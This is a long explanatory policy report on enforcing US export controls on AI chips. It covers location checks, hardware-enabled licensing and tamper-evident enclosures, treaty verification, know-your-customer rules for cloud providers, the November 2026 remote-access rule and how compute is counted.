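Fines are hard to collect. Erich Grunewald, an AI chip researcher whom Transformer interviewed, said that smugglers often work through shell companies that disappear once the chips have gone. If the owners risk losing only $10 million, they make a profit even when they are certain to be caught. A location check would not deter them either, though it could help BIS refuse the next order from the same people.

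Informants could expose smuggling before the chips leave the warehouse, whereas a location check can only detect a move that has already happened. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. A warehouse worker whose tip led to a $40 million fine would receive at least $4 million, and a smuggler would struggle to match that for every employee who knew about the scheme. But BIS could pay rewards only from fines it collected, so they would work best against companies with assets in the United States, such as server builders.

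Supporters of the bill answer that inspectors alone have not been enough. The sponsors' letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton cites the ways smugglers have hidden chips, including the replica servers in the Super Micro indictment. Location verification and inspections also work well together. An officer who can visit only a quarter of the region's sites would do better to start with those where chips have stopped replying. Without enough officers, nobody would follow up on the 21,000 silent chips in the earlier example.

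CSIS also proposes a compromise: buyers who volunteer for location checks would get their licences faster. Smugglers would not volunteer, which would give officials a reason to look at them more closely. The arrangement may not need a new law. In March 2026 the bill's sponsors asked Lutnick to start implementing some of its provisions before Congress acted, which suggests they think the Commerce Department already has the power.

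### Objections to checks and objections to compulsion

Some of these objections apply to any location check, even one a customer has asked for, while others apply only to checks required by law. Flynn, for example, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are but objects to the government ordering them to. The version of the bill the House committee approved in March 2026 addresses some objections by allowing audits, inventories and company declarations as well as timed signals.

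| Objection | What it applies to | Does it survive the choice of methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could exploit the software | Any remote check | Only where the Commerce Department requires a remote check |
| Operators could not freely switch off a faulty check | Compulsion | Only where the Commerce Department requires a remote check |
| Foreign buyers would distrust American chips | Mostly compulsion | Yes, since an audit ordered by Washington may also put them off |
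| Smugglers could fool the check | Any check | Yes, though audits and signals have different weaknesses |
| Some data centres have no outside connection | Remote checks | No, because an inspector can visit |
| Six months is too short | Compulsion | No, because the deadline is now a year |
| A chip's location does not reveal who uses it | Any location check | Yes |

The Commerce Department chooses the method, so a company that dislikes remote checks cannot choose audits instead. The security objections therefore depend on a decision that officials have not made yet. The last objection, which CSIS also raises, is the hardest to answer because neither a signal nor an inventory would show who is renting a chip.

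### Tests that could settle the disputes

An independent laboratory could resolve much of the security dispute by attacking a working version of the check. CSIS suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a technical review before any mandate. Testers could try to impersonate a trusted server, reach a customer's data through the check or interrupt the chip's work. They could then try the same attacks on the management software that data centres already use. If the check gave them no new way to attack, the main security objection would be much weaker. Because testing can't prove that no flaws exist, it would also help to publish every flaw found later and how long the maker took to fix it.

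A test of whether tracking reduces sales may already be under way. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). If tracking drives buyers away, orders from these companies should fall compared with orders from foreign customers that do not face the requirement.

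Eleven days earlier, the United States had begun to require licences for most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. That could also reduce orders, so the comparison would be more reliable in countries outside the new rule. Nvidia's total revenue would reveal little if other customers quickly bought the chips that the neoclouds turned down, so the company would have to disclose which orders it lost and what the neoclouds bought instead. If they bought from Huawei, the trade associations' warning would look sound. If they bought from AMD, they were avoiding Nvidia's policy but still trusted American chips, and a law that covered both companies would remove their reason to switch.

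## The case for building controls and tamper evidence into chips

A chip that can sign a reply to a location check could also sign other statements, such as how many operations it has performed. It could run below full speed until its owner proved they had permission to use it fully. Some researchers therefore see location as the first of several things that hardware could verify or enforce.

Two American reports put this idea to policymakers in January 2024. One of them, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that leading firms' chips already had many of the necessary features. The iPhone, for example, uses on-chip security to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

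Ten days later, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, published a working paper on two ways to limit the use of American-designed chips. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces its abstract. The paper's subtitle gives its aim as exempting items from export classes 3A090 and 4A090, meaning that chips that could not do the prohibited work might not need to be restricted.

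### A licence the chip must renew

RAND called its first mechanism "offline licensing". The licence is a digital file that lets one chip do a set amount of work, and it is separate from the export licence that BIS grants. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The licence provider, which could be the chipmaker or a regulator, records the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and the amount of work allowed in the file, then signs it with a secret key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot alter, so it can reject forgeries. It also rejects licences for other chips and those it has already used. A meter counts down the allowance, and when it reaches zero the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

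The meter could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. At 1.5 billion ticks a second, an allowance of 10^16 ticks would last about 77 days of continuous use. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence has run out falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. If the Singapore reseller in the earlier example sent its 2,000 chips to Shenzhen and the provider stopped renewing their licences, the buyer would eventually have the equivalent of 20 full-speed chips.

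However, the provider would first have to learn that the chips had moved, for instance from a failed location check or an inspector's report. A smuggler could also collect licences in advance and use them later. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a protected clock in the chip, so that a licence would expire on a fixed date as well as after a fixed amount of work.

Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some processors. CNAS thinks a firmware update could add an early version of such licensing to AI chips bound for risky destinations. Its main, stronger design uses a hardened security module that stops the chip from running if the firmware or the licence is out of date. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), by the researcher James Petrie, instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for permission separately. Ansari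 reports that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. However, Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers protect the blocks themselves against attack.

A renewable licence is a kill switch in the sense Nvidia objects to, because someone other than the owner can stop the chip by not renewing the licence.

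### Limits on the links between chips

RAND's second mechanism, the "fixed set", would let a chip communicate quickly with only a few others. The chip would still be useful for small jobs but would be hard to build into a large training cluster. The chips come in a pod, exchange data at full speed inside it and communicate much more slowly with anything outside. Ansari describes a proposal, which began with a BIS request for comment, to keep outside traffic below 1 gigabyte a second, compared with about 900 gigabytes a second over an H100's fast links to its neighbours.

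A fixed set of chips makes repairs awkward, because the pod will not accept a replacement for a broken chip. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which a regulator's signed instruction sets how many partners each chip may have. A chip could enforce the cap by encrypting everything it sent and giving the key only to approved partners, so that no other chip could read the data.

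*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. The H100 already has dedicated encryption circuits for its slower connection to the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues think the fast links would probably need their own circuits, which would mean changing the chip's design. Management software could report or limit connections sooner, but an owner who wanted to cheat might get around it cheaply.

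New training methods may make the limits less useful. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. A 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes a parameter, so even at 1 gigabyte a second, a copy would transfer in 20 seconds, less than 1 per cent of that interval.

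Leading models are much larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can scale to them. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs without restricting other scientific computing, and rates limits built into the chip as "speculative".

### Signed records of the work done

A signed record lets a chip's owner prove what the chip did, without stopping anyone from using it. AI chips already count their operations, but the owner can reset the counters, so the first change would be a meter that the owner cannot reset. The meter would pass its count to a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs there. The chip would sign the count with its secret key, and an auditor would check the signature and add up the counts from all the chips.

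Suppose a government requires developers to report any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the European threshold. If the 2,000 chips in Malaysia are H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak, they would take nearly five months to reach it. If the data centre's declared jobs account for only half of the operations the meters recorded, the other half could include part of an unreported model's training. If the declared jobs account for all of them, the owner has shown that those chips did no hidden training. The auditor still needs a list of the chips from another source, since an owner could leave a few hundred out.

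A total does not show what kind of work the chips did. To check this, Petrie and Aarne describe a method in which the chip takes snapshots of its memory at random moments and stores a short digital fingerprint of each. The developer later gives the auditor the full snapshots, the code and the training data. The auditor can then check that the snapshots match the fingerprints and that the code and data account for the changes from one snapshot to the next. Few developers would show all that to a rival or a foreign government, so Petrie and Aarne also want automated checks that would run on the chip and release only a certificate that the job had passed.

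Early versions need only software and the keys that recent chips already have. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such records in 2025. But in April 2025, Nvidia's protected mode worked only within a single server, and a large training run uses thousands of chips.

### One device for all three

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general design of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. It is part of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors everything that goes in or out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. The guarantee processor can sign claims about the chip's work and, if configured to, enforce rules such as a licence or a cap on cluster size. It could also block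 the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months, for example. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of governments.

| Mechanism | What it would enforce or prove | Early version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence | Only chips with current permission run at full speed | Firmware update | Hardened security module in new chips |
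| Limits on links | Chips cannot form a large training cluster | Management software or network equipment | Encrypted fast links in new chips |
| Signed records | How much work the chips did, and of what kind | Software using existing keys | Protected meters in new chips |
| Guarantee processor | Any of the above | Replacement network card | Processor built into new chips, with an enclosure |

CNAS estimates that leading firms could harden the hardware in 18 months to four years. Buyers would then need time to replace their old chips. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add changes to the chip or its circuit board across all the leading designs. They allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers began in December 2026, the older chips would reach that point between the summer of 2030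 and late 2034.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which rules out new chip designs. A replacement network card could be quicker. It would sit on the path between servers, and another company could make it without Nvidia's help. Firmware would be quicker still, but the chip will only run firmware signed by its manufacturer.

Some of the demand may come from AI developers, who want to stop thieves from copying their models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for chips that run only authorised, signed code and protect models even from physical attacks on the hardware. Governments could add an incentive. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers easier access to export markets if they build in specified security features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes lowering the limit on small shipments to less trusted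 countries, but keeping the old limit of 1,700 for chips that BIS certifies as "High Security".

### Why physical possession is the hard case

Most chip security protects an owner's data from outsiders, but a chip that enforces export controls may have to withstand attacks by its owner, who has physical access to it, spare chips to practise on and no deadline. According to the RAND paper, as quoted by Ansari, the H100's security features were designed for shared cloud computers and do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

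The tamper resistance a chip needs depends on how much its owner fears being caught cheating. CNAS distinguishes owners who would spend little on cheating and are very afraid of being caught, owners who would spend heavily but still want to hide it, and owners who do not care who finds out. An American cloud company probably belongs in the first group. A smuggler whose chips are already in Shenzhen belongs in the last, because no one will inspect them there.

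Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered with it. That would worry a cloud company, but not a smuggler in Shenzhen. Stopping the smuggler requires tamper-resistant hardware, which makes interference too expensive, or hardware that responds to interference by erasing its keys or destroying the chip.

The secret key needs the most protection. Anyone who copied it could use another machine to sign false statements as the chip, including replies to a location check. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own secret key, so that no copy ever exists outside the chip, and that a registry hold only the matching public key. The secret key is safer in a small, separate security circuit than in the main processor, because the circuit has fewer functions and so fewer places where a flaw could occur.

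Rohlf (2024), a software security specialist, argues that the cost of an attack must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, and he doubts that designers can meet that standard. Suppose it costs $5 million to find a flaw that opens every chip of one type. A smuggler with 2,000 chips would pay $2,500 per chip, well below the extra $10,000 per chip that the reseller in the earlier example hoped to make. But if every chip needed $20,000 of laboratory work, the scheme would lose money.

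Ansari applies similar reasoning to governments. A state laboratory can open and alter a single chip, but doing the same to thousands is implausibly expensive. A back door added during design or manufacture is a greater danger because it would reach every chip in a production run. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues reviewed the defences against such back doors and found none sufficient by itself.

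### Enclosures that detect a break-in

A sensing enclosure has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. A circuit measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge), and cutting or drilling changes the reading. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. A battery keeps the sensors working while the machine is unplugged or in transit. When they detect an intrusion, the device erases its keys and, if designed to, burns out part of the chip.

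Another design needs no battery. It uses a physically unclonable function, which derives the key by measuring tiny physical variations in the enclosure. If somebody cuts the enclosure wall, the measurements change and the device can no longer reproduce the key. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within about a millisecond, so this design may also need active sensors.

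AI chips are difficult to enclose because they get so hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must carry out through the security barrier. Enclosing a whole rack is easier than enclosing each chip, but the rack should stay shut for as long as possible, which makes repairs a problem. If each chip in a rack of 72 has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, there is about an even chance that at least one will fail. The owner would then have to open the enclosure, tolerate the dead chip or pay for spares inside.

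Petrie and Aarne guess that a typical buyer would tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent, or about 5 per cent if regulations required it. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, 5 per cent would allow $1,250 for the enclosure and the guarantee processor.

Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had built the flexHEG device or Petrie's embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. The nearest evidence on how well such defences work comes from the small security processors that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys. The American standard for these devices, FIPS 140, grades their physical defences. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest grade, level 4, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them.

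A newer approach fills the enclosure with radio waves and looks for changes in how they bounce. Its builders tested their prototype only with metal probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect other materials. Researchers have defeated earlier generations of secure hardware, including an IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures too, though nobody knows the cost per device.

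### Seals and inspectors

Tamper-evident hardware is easier to engineer than hardware that responds to tampering, because it needs no battery or self-destruct circuit. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals and round-the-clock cameras, and data centres also have cameras. Even imperfect seals can work if inspectors sample enough chips.

Suppose the Malaysian company has tampered with 200 of its 2,000 chips and an inspector examines 30 at random. If the seals always show tampering, the inspector has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips. If they show it only half the time, the chance is about 79 per cent. But if the company has tampered with only 20 chips, the chance is about 26 per cent, even with perfect seals.

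Inspections therefore work well against anyone who needs to alter many chips, but much less well when altering a few is enough. This may be a problem for limits on links. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could connect clusters that are supposed to stay separate.

Between visits, each chip could send a regular signal that its enclosure was intact, and inspectors could start with the chips that had stopped sending it. As with location checks, some chips would have stopped only because they were switched off.

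### Old chips and false alarms

Chips that companies have already sold would lack this hardware, including those that reached China lawfully or through smugglers. Rohlf argues that controls give no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, because an adversary will use the chips that don't. He also points to China's investment in making its own chips.

Petrie and Aarne respond that old chips stop mattering for the most advanced models within about four years, and that owners could add a guarantee processor to some existing machines. That is a fair answer to worries about the next leading model, but it does little about weapons research that needs only modest computing power, and nothing about new Chinese chips.

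These controls could also disable lawful buyers' chips by mistake. If self-destructing enclosures gave one false alarm per 1,000 chips a year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about two a week. At $25,000 each, the losses would come to $2.5 million a year, and some of the failures would interrupt training runs. A fault at a licence provider could do more damage at once by stopping every chip whose licence was due for renewal.

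Longer licences and a gradual slowdown would give honest buyers time to fix a problem, but would give smugglers the same time. A smuggler whose chips had just received the 77-day allowance described earlier could use them for 77 days before the licence had any effect. Signed records avoid this trade-off because they cannot stop a chip. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

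### Who holds the off switch

A licence provider could disable a customer's chips for reasons unrelated to smuggling or safety. A country that ran its hospitals or armed forces on American chips would have to trust every future American government not to do so. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering cannot solve and expects countries that import chips to resist.

Petrie and colleagues would reduce the danger by requiring several governments to sign any change to the rules, so that no single state could use them against a rival. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of this shared control or settled what happens when one government does not respond to a request to sign. The other governments can outvote it if chips keep working without its signature, but it has a veto if the chips stop working.

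Governments could also misuse the records to watch companies or suppress research. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that badly designed controls on computing power could harm privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power, and they suggest guardrails. O'Gara and colleagues would confine monitoring to the most powerful data-centre chips, which made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. They also favour judicial review, designs open to public inspection and a rule that no data leaves the chip without its owner's knowledge. A funding call, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, would limit location data too, with the chip revealing which country it is in but not exactly where.

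In a December 2024 report, CNAS replies that the alternative could be worse, because without export controls, keeping advanced AI from malicious users might require intrusive surveillance. That is a reason to prefer narrow hardware checks to broad monitoring, but the checks might not stay narrow. A later government could repeal a privacy law more easily than it could change the rules on a chip that required other countries' signatures for any change, if engineers could make such a chip secure.

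### Why some authors care more about treaties

CNAS sees export control as an especially promising early use for these tools. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the tools' most distinctive advantages lie in international governance.

An exporter can refuse to sell chips to a buyer it distrusts, but the United States and China cannot deal with each other's existing data centres that way. If they agreed to limit dangerous AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors reading its code. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the two could find an outside body they both trust. A guarantee processor with a public design could replace part of the inspection. For example, it could certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing power to train, without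 revealing how its developer trained it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. States might agree to assess the risks to international security before releasing powerful models widely, and would then want to check that others had done so.

Verifying a treaty may also require less of the hardware than stopping chip smugglers does. A government that has signed a treaty wants to avoid being caught breaking it and may have agreed to admit inspectors, so tamper-evident chips could be enough. Ansari recommends tamper evidence as the standard and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for signs of cheating but cannot switch off a reactor.

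States would still need a reason to comply with an agreement. Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple model in which an agreement is stable if three conditions hold. Cheating must be detectable early enough that the cheater has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the resulting race. Both sides must see at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in uncontrolled development. Neither side can value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

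In a rough calculation, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing. If cheating carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and otherwise a 75 per cent chance of winning, it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the value of cheating falls to 0.9. The result depends on how dangerous leaders believe cheating is, and a leader who saw little risk would have good reason to cheat.

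Even a well-designed treaty would have gaps. A state that makes its own chips could withdraw gradually by leaving out the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues also accept that hardware cannot determine how people use a result. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

The treaty and the hardware it relies on may also not be ready at the same time. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature and could take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. At that pace, work that began in December 2026 would finish in late 2032 at the earliest. The mechanisms also depend on allied countries being able to insist on them, which those countries can do while a few of their companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this advantage could fade between about 2032 and 2036.

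*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, offers an approach that could save time by using separate hardware instead of waiting for a new generation of AI chips. Governments would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up one data centre that all parties had verified, where they could run checks without exposing secrets. According to the report, this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Every party would still have to declare its data centres and let the equipment in.

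## The case for checking who uses computing power and for what

Location checks and tamper-evident enclosures guard against someone moving or altering a chip. A company that cannot buy AI chips may not need to move or alter any, because it can rent them. A laboratory in Beijing can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, send its code and training data, and download the finished model a few months later, while the chips pass every location check.

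Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want companies that rent out chips to establish who their customers are. Some proposals would also have the companies report how much computing those customers do. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), arguing that renting gives a government finer control than selling. A seller loses control of a chip at delivery, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

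### Why renting fell outside the controls

Until late 2026, American export controls mostly did not cover rented computing power. BIS has long treated an export as hardware, software code or technical information leaving the country, and a customer who uses a computer remotely does not receive the computer. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing capacity and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

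That opinion was more than 13 years old when the AI chip controls began. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Under that opinion, however, the same subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without anyone needing a licence.

Avellar and Grunewald point to one exception. BIS has said that Americans may need a licence to help train an AI model if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in an arms-embargoed country. According to the legal note *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), exporters selling H200 chips to China must also describe to BIS how the buyer screens remote users. Neither measure affected a Malaysian provider with an ordinary commercial tenant from China.

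### Know-your-customer proposals from 2021 to 2025

The idea of a know-your-customer rule for the cloud comes from banking, where banks have to establish who their customers are before opening an account. The first American proposal came on 19 January 2021, the day before President Trump left office, when he signed Executive Order 13984. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers who rented American servers for an attack and then disappeared, and had nothing to do with AI.

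Under President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, providers would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a single-site cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s, so very few customers would have qualified.

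BIS combined the two orders in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. The rule would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same and certify every year that their own checks were in place. A provider that learned a foreign customer was training a model that met the technical conditions would have had 15 days to report it.

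Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost of verifying every foreign account and warned that customers would leave for foreign providers with fewer checks. The Biden administration ended without issuing a final rule. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had been the basis for the AI reports.

Even a final rule would not have applied to the Malaysian example. It covered American providers and the foreign companies that resold their services, so a Malaysian company that owned its own chips would have had no duties. The rule would also have allowed a Chinese customer to keep renting after identifying itself, unless the Commerce Department intervened.

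Egan and Heim's scheme addressed the problem more directly. They proposed a threshold, which the government would update as technology changed, so that only customers doing the most advanced work came under scrutiny. Providers would keep records on those customers and report the risky ones. They also wanted the United States to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, because otherwise a customer could use a provider abroad.

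The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, controlled the export of some models' weights, so a cloud provider that helped a foreign customer train such a model could become an accomplice to an illegal export. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that providers were expected to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if the export needed one.

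### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed much of the gap. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS issued the 132-page rule without the usual advance notice and comment. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

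BIS tied the licence to the chips rather than declaring that renting is an export. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those places. BIS will review these applications case by case, as it now does for exports of H200s to China.

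"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H200s. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" centres that share work and data over a network as if they were one site. An operator with 500 chips for Chinese customers in Johor and another 500 in Singapore would exceed the limit only if the two sites were linked.

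The server builder in the earlier example already needs a licence because its 2,000 chips are going to Malaysia. If it knows that the data-centre company plans to rent 1,000 of them to a laboratory in Beijing, it needs a licence for that use as well. If the laboratory signs up only after the chips arrive, the data-centre company must get the licence for that use. Putting the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't remove the need for a licence, because BIS has removed the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

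American-owned buyers in Malaysia and the other four newly listed countries are exempt from the destination licence if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. That exemption does not cover renting to Chinese companies, so an American cloud provider in Johor would still need a licence to receive chips for a large Chinese tenant.

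Data centres that already had such tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat matters because BIS cannot easily collect a fine from a Malaysian company but can stop it from buying more chips. BIS also says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Morrison Foerster expect a dispute over earlier rentals too. They call the rule's claims about the legal status of those rentals "contestable", and companies that relied on BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014 have an obvious defence.

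The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than other advanced AI. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent 5,000 chips to recommend shoes, but needs a provider that holds a licence if it wants to train a large language model on them. The provider now has to know what the chips are used for as well as who is renting them.

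### What the rule leaves to Congress

The rule requires a licence for moving chips, so it appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 chips in California, nobody exports or re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country. BIS's summary refers only to "overseas data centers".

The Remote Access Security Act could fill that gap. It would let BIS regulate remote access that poses a risk to national security or foreign policy. Representative Mike Lawler of New York and Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, both Republicans, sponsored its House and Senate versions. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from a data-centre supplier. The bill was still before Congress when Avellar and Grunewald wrote about it in the summer of 2026.

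A law would also be harder to undo than the November rule. BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later, and a future administration could abandon the remote-access rule too. But the bill would give BIS a power without requiring it to use that power, so a cloud provider's duties would still depend on regulations.

### What a provider has to find out

Under the November rule, data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries owns or controls those customers, even through intermediaries. A few months earlier, Avellar and Grunewald had described what a thorough check might involve. They were writing mainly about chip exporters, but a cloud provider could follow the same steps.

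The provider first collects the customer's legal name, registration number and address, the names of its owners, directors and senior executives, the size of each owner's share, and a statement of what the customer plans to do. It then compares those names with government lists of restricted companies and people. Specialised services such as WireScreen can search corporate filings for links that the customer did not mention. Finally, the provider signs a form stating that it found no warning signs, or explaining how it resolved the ones it found.

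Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a computing provider for 1,000 H200s. Its registration papers name a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which is owned by a technology firm in Hangzhou. The provider needs a licence because the ultimate parent is Chinese. If the owner is instead a Singaporean businessman who has agreed to pass the finished model to the Hangzhou firm, the provider still needs a licence, because the rule covers computing supplied indirectly or on a Chinese company's behalf. But the ownership records would not show the link to the Hangzhou firm, and the provider would be breaking the rule only if it had "knowledge" of the arrangement.

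Avellar and Grunewald consider these checks useful before a sale but unsuitable for continuous monitoring. A cloud provider can monitor customers more easily than a chip seller can, because its customers have to keep logging in and paying. If the Singaporean company's bills are paid from Hangzhou, or its engineers always connect from there, the provider has a warning sign that it would not have found in a company register. But a careful customer can hide its internet address and pay through a bank in Singapore.

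Providers also have a reason not to check customers too closely, since a tenant with 1,000 chips is a valuable customer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that independent auditors, accredited by BIS, could confirm that companies had done their checks. No such accreditation system exists yet. The audits would also depend on companies reporting which customers were large enough to need a check, so BIS would have to compare those reports with its own licence and shipment records to find customers the companies had left out.

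### How to count computation

Knowing the customer's name does not reveal how much computing the customer has done. Compute accounting tries to measure that. The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

computation = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The calculation has to include the percentage of peak speed that the chips achieve, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and the customer uses them at 40 per cent of that peak. The total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is about three times the European Union's threshold for extra duties but less than a third of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's 2023 order, which the same chips would take about 290 days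 to reach.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how a provider could measure and report each customer's computing use. The provider collects billing records, logs of which machines it assigned to each customer and, if available, readings of how busy the chips were and how much power they drew. It then calculates the total computation for each job. If it cannot measure the share of peak performance the chips reached, it can assume a standard figure or estimate one from the power readings. It adds up each customer's jobs, checks the result against the chip-hours it billed, and reports the totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year.

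The November rule instead uses total processing performance, which measures how much computing a customer could do each second, while the European threshold counts all the operations used to train a model. If the 10,000 chips in the example were H200s, they would exceed BIS's limit 13 times over before the customer had run anything. A Chinese company that rented 750 H200s would stay within BIS's limit, but a model trained on them at 40 per cent of peak performance would pass the European threshold after about 13 months.

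A limit on capacity is easier to enforce than a limit on total operations, because the provider only has to count the chips available to a customer instead of keeping accurate records for months. But a limit on total operations more closely matches governments' concerns about the largest models.

### How splitting and misreporting change the total

The table shows how the records of the same 90-day job could change. The first row gives the true total, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

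| What happens | What the records show |
|---|---|
| One provider reports everything correctly | 3.1 × 10^25 operations |
| The customer uses four providers in turn, for 22.5 days each | 7.8 × 10^24 at each provider |
| The provider reports 10 per cent of peak instead of 40 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| The provider leaves out half the chip-hours | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| The provider ignores the share of peak and assumes 100 per cent | 7.8 × 10^25 |

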